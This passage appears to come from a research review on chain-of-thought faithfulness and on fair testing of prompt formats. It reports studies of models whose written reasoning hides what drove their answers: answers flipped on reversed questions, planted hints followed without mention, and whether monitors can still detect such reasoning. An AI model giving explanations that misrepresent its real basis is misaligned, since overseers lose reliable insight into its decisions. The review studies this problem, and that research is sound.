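Other studies of pattern learning also found problems with reasoning models. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models that wrote long chains of thought used 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models answering directly and did no better. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025), models had to infer hidden rules in chess, dice and card games. Reasoning models often did worse than non-reasoning ones, but better-structured steps improved their accuracy without retraining. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) found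 that GPT-4o was generally more accurate than the reasoning model o3-mini at judging strings from artificial grammars, but o3-mini behaved more like human adults on a task about plural endings. Comparisons between different models have the same weakness as the 36.3-point figure.

Reasoning can also lower accuracy on perception tasks. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that longer reasoning led to more mistakes about what an image showed, especially in tests that depend heavily on visual detail. In *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (2026), an audio model with reasoning was better at multi-step problems than a version without it, but worse at recognising a speaker's gender or emotion.

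The strongest models that Zhang tested in late 2026 avoided the drop in accuracy on spatial questions. On a set of deliberately difficult pictures, asking for a chain of thought barely changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 (85.2% without and 84.7% with), GPT-6 Astra (91.3% and 93.2%) or Gemini 4 Argon (96.7% and 96.9%). Many of their "direct" answers followed hidden reasoning, so the results don't show how accurate these models are without reasoning.

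A better sign is that these three models could contradict what they had written. When Zhang kept their written reasoning but swapped the picture for one with the opposite answer, they usually followed the new picture. Three other models, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, almost always followed their text, but Zhang had turned off their hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning just before the answer may therefore be what lets a model check the picture again. Even with it, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong more than half the time when it saw, for a second time, the 17 difficult pictures that it had originally described wrongly.

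## Plausible reasoning that does not explain the answer

In the grammar and picture experiments, a model often wrote something false and then answered accordingly, so its text explained the mistake. But reasoning can also look sound without being what led to the answer. Faithfulness is how well written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is unusually simple to check with comparative questions, because an experimenter can reverse the comparison.

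### The river and the salt flat

The Ajay River is in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24° south. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) describes separate conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned step by step about the two places. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it named the same two countries but incorrectly answered No, reasoning that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense.

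In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. If knowing the hemispheres is enough to answer the first question, it is also enough to answer the second. Each reply looks reasonable by itself, but neither includes the fact that the standard depends on which place comes first in the question.

### 4,834 pairs and three conditions

The team built 4,834 pairs of this kind from 29 datasets, on topics such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the areas of towns. They chose obscure items to make the questions hard, and used another model to remove questions that seemed ambiguous. Fifteen models, plus one without instruction tuning, answered each question ten times. In the prompt, the team stated that the question had a clear Yes or No answer and told the model to think step by step first.

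A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions with the same property and comparison, such as "longer than" for books, the model's share of Yes answers was at least 5 points away from 50%. The correct answer was Yes for exactly half of these questions.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

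In the example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99% of the time about the river and 37% of the time about the salt flat.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode off | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
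| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two unfaithful pairs with the short reasoning budget and slightly more with the much longer one. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning was less faithful. The short-budget version gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, often citing a lack of information, compared with 6.5% for the long-budget version. On some of those questions, the longer reasoning ended with an invented reason to answer Yes or No.

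Chance can also produce pairs that meet the conditions. Suppose a model ignored the items completely and answered Yes 60% of the time. A gap of at least five correct answers in the right direction requires at least 15 Yes answers out of 20, so it would have an unfaithful pair with probability

$$P(B\ge 15)\approx 12.6\%,\qquad B\sim\text{Binomial}(20,\,0.6)$$

That is close to GPT-4o-mini's rate. But with only five replies to each question, this imaginary model's rate would rise to about 17%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the team also collected 100 replies to each question in the unfaithful pairs. On average, 76% of the pairs still met the conditions. Almost none would have if the models were guessing, so most of these models' unfaithful pairs reflect stable patterns.

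Ambiguity is harder to rule out for the models with the lowest rates. One member of the team judged 2% of a sample of the remaining pairs to be ambiguous, which is several times DeepSeek R1's entire rate. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the long budget answered both that the city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad has a smaller area than Mérida. Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 27 km², and English Wikipedia gives 59 km². Improvements to the ambiguity filter had already lowered the models' rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

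### What the patterns would look like in an attribute list

Arcuschin and colleagues found two main ways in which models supported the same answer to opposite questions. Sometimes a model changed a fact. Gemini 1.5 Pro always put the novel *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages. It usually put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages when asked whether that book was longer, but at around 600 when asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer. In other cases a model switched arguments, as with the river and the salt flat. Models also sometimes kept the same reasoning but failed to change the final Yes or No.

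The table rewrites the first two examples as attribute lists and uses the invented rivers Arlen and Bress for the third.

| Pattern | List for the first question | List for the reversed question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | *The Great Hunt*: 800 pages; *House of Leaves*: 700 pages | *House of Leaves*: 700 pages; *The Great Hunt*: 600 pages | Yes, Yes |
| Switched argument | Ajay River: Northern Hemisphere; Salar de Arizaro: Southern Hemisphere | Salar de Arizaro: South America; Ajay River: Asia | No, No |
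| Unchanged answer | Arlen: 900 km; Bress: 400 km | Bress: 400 km; Arlen: 900 km | Yes, Yes |

A reader who saw only one of the two lists would notice nothing odd in the first two rows unless they knew the books' lengths. A template that requires latitudes would prevent the switch from hemispheres to continents, and a program that compares the entries would prevent the error in the last row. Neither would stop a model from changing a page count to suit the question, but asking for each book's length in a separate prompt would, because those prompts wouldn't include the comparison.

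The mix of patterns varied greatly between models. All of DeepSeek R1's unfaithful pairs involved changed facts, and 15% involved switched arguments. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 51% and 78%. The paper describes the failure to change the final answer as less common, but in its own breakdown this occurred in 69% of GPT-4o-mini's unfaithful pairs and 94% of those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode off. These percentages are rough, because another model classified the pairs and its agreement with other judges was only moderate.

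### Did the answer come first?

Arcuschin and colleagues think the wording of a question biases a model towards Yes or No, and the model then writes reasoning to fit. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalization. They also consider a rival explanation, in which the wording changes which facts the model recalls and those facts then determine the answer. In that case, the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, but not why it recalled those facts. Lehmann and colleagues' impression that Qwen3 chose rivers first and found numbers afterwards can be doubted for the same reason.

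A question about two Indian films shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. When asked whether *Taal* was released later than *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode answered Yes in 25 of 25 replies. When asked the reverse, it answered Yes in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but one reply dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990 and another to 2013. When asked only for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model said it didn't know with reasoning off, and gave years from 1987 to 2013 with reasoning on. It may have leaned towards Yes and picked a year to match. Or the words "released later than" may have led it to produce a later year, and the Yes followed from the year.

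Earlier results on recall offer little support for the rival explanation. Calderon and colleagues found that facts are harder to recall when a question reverses the direction of the original text. Swapping two films in a comparison doesn't reverse that direction, because the model still has to go from a film's name to its date. Their results concern facts that a model has stored, though, and Claude seems not to have stored this one.

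The team trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it read the prompt, to look for a leaning before the reasoning began. The probes predicted how often the model would say Yes to each type of question, including types left out of their training. The best probe accounted for 67% of the variation, a somewhat inflated figure because it is the best result from many layers and positions in the prompt. The result also fits both explanations, since the type of question could equally influence which facts the model recalls. Collecting more replies shows that the pattern is stable, but not what causes it.

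If inconsistency came only from having to choose Yes or No, letting models answer "N/A" should have removed it. With that option, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06% for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o-mini. It rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off. The forced choice therefore seems to explain most of the inconsistency in some models and very little in others.

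The best evidence against the recall explanation comes from pairs in which the model used the same facts both times but argued differently. In the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% were of this kind. But in a median of 52%, the facts changed and the argument didn't, so the recall explanation remains possible for those pairs. An inconsistent pair shows that something missing from the reasoning affected at least one of the answers, but doesn't by itself show that the model settled on an answer first. The team likewise claims only to have measured behavioural faithfulness, which is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to match a model's internal process.

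### Starting with a favourite

A more direct test measures a model's leaning before it writes anything. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the probability $P_i$ that each model gave to each of $n$ answer options without reasoning, and measured how undecided it was by

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i\log P_i$$

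If a model gives each of two rivers a probability of 50%, $H$ is 1. If it gives one 95% and the other 5%, $H$ is 0.29.

On CommonsenseQA, the more strongly Mistral-7B favoured one option before reasoning, the shorter its reasoning was, the less it explained why the other options were wrong, and the more likely it was to support the option it had favoured. Mistral also tended to stay wrong when it started out confident and wrong. This suggests bias, which the agreement alone would not, because a model that starts out confident and right should keep its initial answer.

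In another experiment, the team gave each model reasoning written by a different model. They chose cases where this reasoning contained enough information to answer the question but supported a different answer from the one the receiving model favoured. Mistral gave the answer the reasoning supported 83% of the time when its own preference was weak, but only 51% of the time when that preference was strong. If attribute lists work the same way, even a complete and accurate list may fail to correct a wrong answer that the model strongly favours.

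*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found reasoning that followed an already settled answer mostly in cases where the model was correct. If a model has already settled on the correct answer to which of two rivers is longer, writing the lengths afterwards doesn't make that answer less accurate, but the lengths explain it less than they seem to.

### Planted hints

In the experiments on question pairs, the bias came from the model itself, whereas earlier tests introduced one through the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25%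 of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Young repeated the test with 12 open reasoning models, which mentioned the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. These rates depend on what counts as a mention, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. A user who sees only the final reply, including any attribute list in it, could therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

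Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models on questions each model could already answer, adding a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5, which chose the wrong option without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option when given no hint. The effect mostly disappeared when understanding the hint required a calculation, partly because models that followed such hints usually wrote out the calculation.

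A model comparing four apartments by adding up their features probably needs to write down some of the work, which a reader can then check. But deciding which of two familiar rivers is longer takes so little work that the model may not need written steps.

### Cutting reasoning short and adding mistakes

Interfering with the reasoning can show whether an answer depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the team changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the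 options, and chose 4.67%, so the written numbers clearly affected its answer.

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest set, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so its answers could have differed in at most about 8% of cases. The low figure shows that the model didn't need its reasoning on that set, but the reasoning could still have correctly explained why the answer was right.

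A model's answers can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning makes them less accurate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on several tests where it raised accuracy.

### Incomplete but still informative

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret models, and argues against this. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can include everything that affected an answer.

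One argument is that a model may mention a hint if given more chances. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 replies for nearly 90% of questions. Two small Llama models stayed below 50%, and extra replies made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answer. But a mention in one reply doesn't make the other 15 complete. The model used to detect mentions was also unreliable. In a manual check, only 36% of the replies it labelled as mentioning the hint actually did. If a model wrongly applied that label to one reply in ten, it would find at least one "mention" in 16 replies 81% of the time, even if none of them mentioned the hint.

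Their other argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on counting mentions. Let $x$ be a question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint. Let $c$ be reasoning written without the hint and $c_h$ reasoning written with it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint's direct and indirect effects are the averages over many questions of

$$p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\quad\text{and}\quad p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

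To measure the indirect effect, the model is given the plain question together with reasoning written when the hint was in the prompt. If this raises the probability of the hinted answer from 10% to 30%, the extra 20 points must come from the reasoning, because the hint is no longer in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects for the professor hint in all three small models, even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. In those cases, the reasoning still helped cause the answer.

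Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced how a hint's influence builds up. They took 40 pieces of reasoning that followed a hint without mentioning it, and copied progressively longer parts of each into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at a single sentence. The team call this nudged reasoning, and argue that a hint slightly biases many small choices, including which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

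This kind of nudging could explain the changing film dates, and it could affect an attribute list even if every entry is true. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified made the model less likely to choose an interview. The name affected which considerations the model raised, but a recruiter could check every statement against the résumé and find no errors.

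Incomplete reasoning may still be good enough for some purposes. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether it is enough for developers to monitor a model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were too complex to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 replies that used such clues, METR found only three that plausibly left out both the clue and the steps for working it out. Models often didn't mention simple clues, but another model that read the reasoning could still tell 99% of the time that they had used one. It wrongly suspected a clue in about 4% of replies written without one.

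Reasoning that does not explain the answer is probably much easier to detect on very hard problems than it would be in comparisons, because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if no real solution precedes it. If a model lists two river lengths and then names the longer river, the text looks the same whether or not the model used the lengths to choose its answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a standard that suits comparisons better. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. An observer who read that the Ajay River isn't south of the Salar de Arizaro because India is in the Northern Hemisphere would expect the model to answer Yes to the reversed question. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No 63% of the time, so its explanation would have misled the observer.

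### A right answer, true attributes and a real cause

A correct answer that follows a list of attributes does not show that the attributes are true or that they led to the answer. A model can use false attributes to reach a correct answer, list true attributes but reach a correct answer without using them, or use true attributes to reach a wrong answer.

| What the model wrote | Is the answer right? | Are the stated facts true? | Did they produce the answer? |
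|---|---|---|---|
| The Ajay River isn't south of the Salar de Arizaro, because they are in different hemispheres | Yes | Yes | Not by themselves, since they didn't settle the reversed question |
| The Salar de Arizaro isn't south of the Ajay River, because they are on different continents | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Zhao E died before Bernard degli Uberti, because she died in 1131 and he died in 1133 | Yes | No | Possibly |
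| *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, because it has 800 pages and the other has 700 | No | No | Possibly |

In the third row, GPT-4o placed Zhao E in the Song dynasty, but she lived in China much earlier, under the Eastern Han dynasty, which ended in 220. The false date happened to fall two years before the cardinal's death, so the answer was still right. Checking only the answer would have missed the mistake, and a similar mistake could easily lead to a wrong answer about someone else.

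Finding out whether the listed attributes produced the answer requires an experiment, such as changing an attribute to see whether the answer changes. Checking that the answer and the attributes are correct is not enough. The experiment also needs to be repeated, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's answers and explanations can both vary between runs. Even a clear result has limits, since *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit information from the prompt that mattered.

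If a model gives the correct lengths of two rivers and names the longer one, someone who only wants that answer doesn't need to know whether the model used the lengths. This matters more to someone who plans to trust the model on the next hundred pairs without checking them. It also matters for the whale question, where there is no answer key and the list may be the only reason to accept the ranking. If the model writes that whales and cows both give milk and then chooses the cow, but would have chosen the cow without the list, the list may still be a good argument for that answer, but it isn't evidence of how the model judges similarity.

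## How to test a prompt format fairly

Suppose a model picks the longer of two rivers 75% of the time when it answers directly and 80% of the time when it first lists each river's attributes. The list may have helped, but the two prompts also differ in wording, and the replies differ in length and layout. Any of these differences can move a score by 5 points without any change in the model's knowledge.

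### How much format alone can change a score

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only trivial details of a prompt, such as spacing, capitalization and the punctuation after a word like "Passage". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, keeping each task's instruction and worked examples the same. The best and worst formats were typically 7.5 points apart. The largest gap was 76 points, with Meta's Llama 2 13B. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points, changing the format made it lose by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

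Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from crude scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% when software compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point when the team let the model write its reply and had a second model judge whether it matched the correct answer. Sclar and colleagues also used option probabilities for their main results, so part of their spread may have the same cause. On maths problems, rule-based software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the model judge's.

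The average score can stay steady across templates even when many individual answers change. People graded the replies to 300 of these questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On the PhD-level questions of GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%.

*Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) found that the order and labels of the options biased GPT-4's answers. Scoring can't explain much of this bias, because the model only had to choose between two labels. Brucks and Toubia gave GPT-4 three sets of five things, such as countries, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. Each set took each position and each label equally often, so an unbiased model would choose the first option, and each label, half the time. GPT-4 chose the first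 option 63% of the time. With letters as labels, it chose B over C 74% of the time. The bias was strongest in the obvious layout, with the sets in the order A, B, C and a question about which is closer, where GPT-4 picked B in 92% of cases.

The fixes a tester might try first didn't work well. Replacing the letters with symbols nearly removed GPT-4's preference for one label, but it then chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54% with letters. In a second experiment, with single words instead of sets, telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random made almost no difference.

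Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's preference for the first option from 68% to 58%, but strengthened GPT-3's. A prompt format can therefore change a bias in a way that looks like a change in knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about the lengths of a set of rivers, and picks the first one 68% of the time when answering directly and 58% of the time when explaining its answer. Explaining would lower its measured accuracy from 68% to 58% if the longer river always came first, and raise it from 32% to 42% if the longer river always came second. Only a test with both orders gives the right result, 50% for both formats.

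Wording also affects similarity scores. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 score the similarity of paired documents that differed in one sentence, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the difference was an added "not", the average score was 81 with a prompt that described four bands of scores, 91 without the bands, and 64 with a scale adapted from a standard test of sentence similarity. The wording changed the size of the effects, but with all three prompts Gemma rated adding "not" as a bigger change in meaning than swapping a name, and swapping "and" with "or" as the smallest change. The team compared prompts on this model only.

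A fourth prompt, the one most like an attribute list, did much worse. Gemma broke each document into short facts instead of giving a score, and a program calculated what share of all the facts appeared in both lists. When the team compared documents with themselves, the average score was 58 instead of 100. A sentence about the christening of a ship called *Stork* scored 33 against itself, because Gemma called the ship "Stork" in one list and "the half-built sloop" in the other. The other three prompts gave identical documents a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

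### Eight conditions and what they separate

Comparing a direct-answer prompt with an attribute-list prompt is enough to show that their scores differ, but finding out why requires testing more conditions. The Arlen and the Bress in the table are the invented rivers from earlier.

| Condition | What the model does when asked whether the Arlen or the Bress is longer |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Names a river |
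| Step by step | Reasons in any form it likes, then names a river |
| Free attribute list | Lists features of its own choosing for each river, then names one |
| Fixed attributes | Gives the source, mouth and length of each river, then names one |
| Separate lists | Fills in those entries for each river in a separate conversation, then receives both lists and names a river |
| Verified attributes | Receives the same entries after someone has checked and corrected them, then names a river |
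| Filler | Has meaningless text as long as the list before its answer, then names a river |
| Answer first | Names a river, then writes the list |

Comparing the step-by-step condition with the direct answer measures the combined effect of extra computation, recalled facts and a worked comparison. The filler condition separates out the effect of extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues used this method for single facts, and it also works for comparisons. The tester should match the length of the filler to the length of the reasoning for each question, since a model may write more about a famous river than an obscure one.

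If a free list beats filler of the same length, the content of the list matters. If it also beats step-by-step reasoning, listing attributes is better than reasoning in whatever form the model prefers. Moving from free to fixed attributes changes two things, because every item gets the same entries and the tester chooses them. On the whale question that choice can settle the answer, so any gain from fixed attributes is partly due to the tester.

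Separate lists show whether the comparison affects the entries, as it did when Arcuschin and colleagues reversed a question about two novels. If separate lists are more accurate than fixed attributes in a single reply, the comparison was probably distorting the entries. Separate lists take three prompts instead of one, and they can introduce mismatches, as when Gemma gave one ship two names.

Testing with verified attributes shows how much false entries reduce accuracy. If accuracy is 80% with the model's own separate lists and 95% with corrected ones, the wrong entries lowered it by 15 points. If accuracy stays at 80% although many entries needed correcting, the model is probably not using the lists. A high score with corrected lists is not evidence that the list format itself helps, because the model received facts it may not have had.

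In the answer-first condition, the prompt includes the request for a list, but the model writes the list after its answer, so the list cannot affect the answer. Any difference from the direct answer must come from the wording of the request. Wei and colleagues used this control for arithmetic, and Xiao and colleagues used it for similarity scores. It takes little extra work, and more studies should use it.

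Few tests need all eight conditions. Someone who only wants to know whether to use a list can compare a list prompt with a direct-answer prompt and a step-by-step prompt. Testers also need filler and answer-first prompts if they want to claim that the list improved the model's recall.

### Running the comparison

Every condition should use the same model, version, reasoning setting and question sentence. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats prompts as different wordings of the same test only if they share the task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By this rule, a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt are separate conditions, and each needs several wordings.

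For each pair of items, the tester should swap the order and also reverse the question. This gives four versions:

- Which is longer, the Arlen or the Bress?
- Which is longer, the Bress or the Arlen?
- Which is shorter, the Arlen or the Bress?
- Which is shorter, the Bress or the Arlen?

Reversing the question can expose a weakness that swapping the order of the items misses. Lehmann and colleagues found that accuracy tended to drop when they asked for the smaller item, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Li (2025) recommends similar checks, borrowed from survey design, when language models label texts for social scientists.

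Similarity questions need more care. With two options, "Which is closer to a whale?" and "Which is farther from a whale?" should have opposite answers. But students in Tversky's study chose the same pair of countries as both more similar and more different, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions may only be answering as people do.

Averaging over all the versions cancels a preference for one position or label. When Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer over 32 versions of each question, GPT-4 chose each set 50% of the time. The balanced design almost guarantees this result, and random answers would also produce it, so they also compared GPT-4's answers about single words with a rough computer measure of similarity. They found that taking the majority made the answers more accurate. A tester should still report the score for each version, since an average of 75% could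 come from 75% in both orders or from 95% in one and 55% in the other.

A fair test also needs several templates, for a similar reason, and they should differ by more than a word or two. Lehmann and colleagues found that models usually gave the same answer to all three wordings of a question. For cities, though, the wordings differed only in whether they began "Only state", "Respond with only" or "Provide only", so this agreement is weak evidence that answers would stay the same under larger changes.

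A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises tests that take one reply per wording, because they can't separate this random variation from an effect of the wording. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness) to zero makes replies more repeatable but doesn't solve the problem, because a model that would get a question right 60% of the time will probably be scored as always right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise and suggests averaging several replies instead.

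How many replies to collect depends on how easily the tester can find new questions. Let $v$ be how much the true gain from a list varies between questions, and $w$ how much the measured gain varies at random between replies to the same question, both measured as variances. With $n$ questions and $K$ replies to each, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{v+w/K}{n}=\frac{Kv+w}{nK}$$

The denominator on the right is the total number of replies, so for a fixed budget the variance is smallest when $K=1$. New questions are better than repeats as long as the tester has unused questions left.

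Whether to repeat questions or add new ones depends on whether the set of questions is fixed, which explains two findings that seem to conflict. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times larger than spending the same budget mostly on new questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated replies can make a test much more sensitive, but Wang's advice is for a fixed set of questions, where only repeats can still reduce the noise. For comparative questions, new pairs are easy to add if the items come from a database, but triplets with human judgments are not.

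Testers should choose their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. If they try many templates and report the best score, luck will inflate it. Suppose ten equally good list templates have scores that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will then be about 3 points above the templates' true accuracy on average. If the tester wrote only one direct prompt, the comparison will favor the list format by those 3 points. The 0.71 that Ozturkler and colleagues reported for their best list length probably includes some of this luck.

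A test with a known correct result is also useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. For attribute lists, the tester could run the direct prompt twice and check that neither run scores higher, and could ask for the Danube's attributes twice and count the entries that change.

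Finally, a test should report cost alongside accuracy. Testing 400 pairs in four versions, with three templates and eight conditions, takes 38,400 answers before any repeats, so it makes sense to run a small pilot first to find out which factors matter. In a safety test that used AI judges, Messing estimated that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Running every combination would cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only 5% more. Users also have to weigh cost against accuracy. If a reply with a list costs as much as ten direct answers, the fair comparison is with the majority vote of ten direct answers, much as Sprague and colleagues suggested for chains of thought.

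### When reasoning can't be switched off

A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra may list attributes in its hidden reasoning even when the prompt asks for a "direct" answer. A test of such a model can't show how it would do without reasoning, but it can show whether asking for a visible list improves the answers, which is all that many users need to know.

Two of the controls also stop working when the model uses hidden reasoning. The answer-first condition works only if the model hasn't seen a list when it answers, but the model may have written one in its hidden reasoning. Similarly, in the filler condition, the model may recall both lengths before the filler begins. Separate lists and verified attributes are still informative because they change the facts the model receives.

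If a list prompt raises accuracy by 4 points and also raises hidden reasoning from 200 tokens to 600, the extra reasoning may explain the gain. Repeating the test at low and high reasoning effort would help separate the effect of the list from that of longer reasoning. A list that adds 6 points at low effort and nothing at high effort probably provides a benefit that longer reasoning provides without it.

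Keeping only the replies with zero reasoning tokens is a poor way to test direct answers. The model reasons on some questions and not others, so those replies will mostly be to questions that are easy for it. The questions that remain may also differ between the two prompts, which would make the comparison unfair in a way that is hard to correct.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

Suppose a model answers 400 questions about 400 different pairs of rivers, once with each prompt:

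| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List answer right | 270 | 50 |
| List answer wrong | 30 | 50 |

The model answers 320 of the 400 questions correctly with the list prompt and 300 with the direct prompt, a gain of 20 questions, or 5 percentage points. Only the 80 questions it answers correctly with one prompt but not the other affect this difference.

To find the margin of error, give each question a score $d_i$ of 1 if only the list prompt was right, −1 if only the direct prompt was right, and 0 otherwise. The average $\bar d$ is 0.05. Miller's formula for the standard error of a paired difference gives

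$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}=\sqrt{\frac{79}{400\times399}}\approx0.022$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. The list prompt probably helped on questions like these, but the true gain could be too small to matter.

Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give an interval of about −0.8 to 10.8, so the result would look inconclusive. Pairing helps because both prompts tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. Wang compares two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A difference has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 points with it, and 2 to 4 points if the tester also averages many replies to each problem.

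The same arithmetic works for human agreement. The tester counts the triplets on which only one of the prompts matches most people's choice.

The interval from 0.6 to 9.4 assumes that the 400 questions are independent, but questions that use different templates for the same pair of rivers are not. If the tester uses five templates and gets the same proportions from 2,000 pairs of answers, the formula gives 3.1 to 6.9 points. But if the templates always produce the same results for a given pair of rivers, the test still has only 400 independent results, and the correct interval is 0.6 to 9.4. The usual remedy is to group all the answers about one pair of rivers into a cluster. Miller found that clustering nearly doubled the standard error on a test that translates 250 maths problems into ten languages, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026)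 describes free software for paired and clustered comparisons.

Related items cause the same trouble. If a model has the wrong length for the Danube, it may get every question about the Danube wrong. In Lehmann and colleagues' dataset, each entity appears in about four pairs on average. Grouping by pair doesn't help, because each pair contains two rivers that may also appear in other pairs. The simplest solution is to use each river only once. A tester who can't do that should resample whole rivers, with all their pairs, when estimating the interval.

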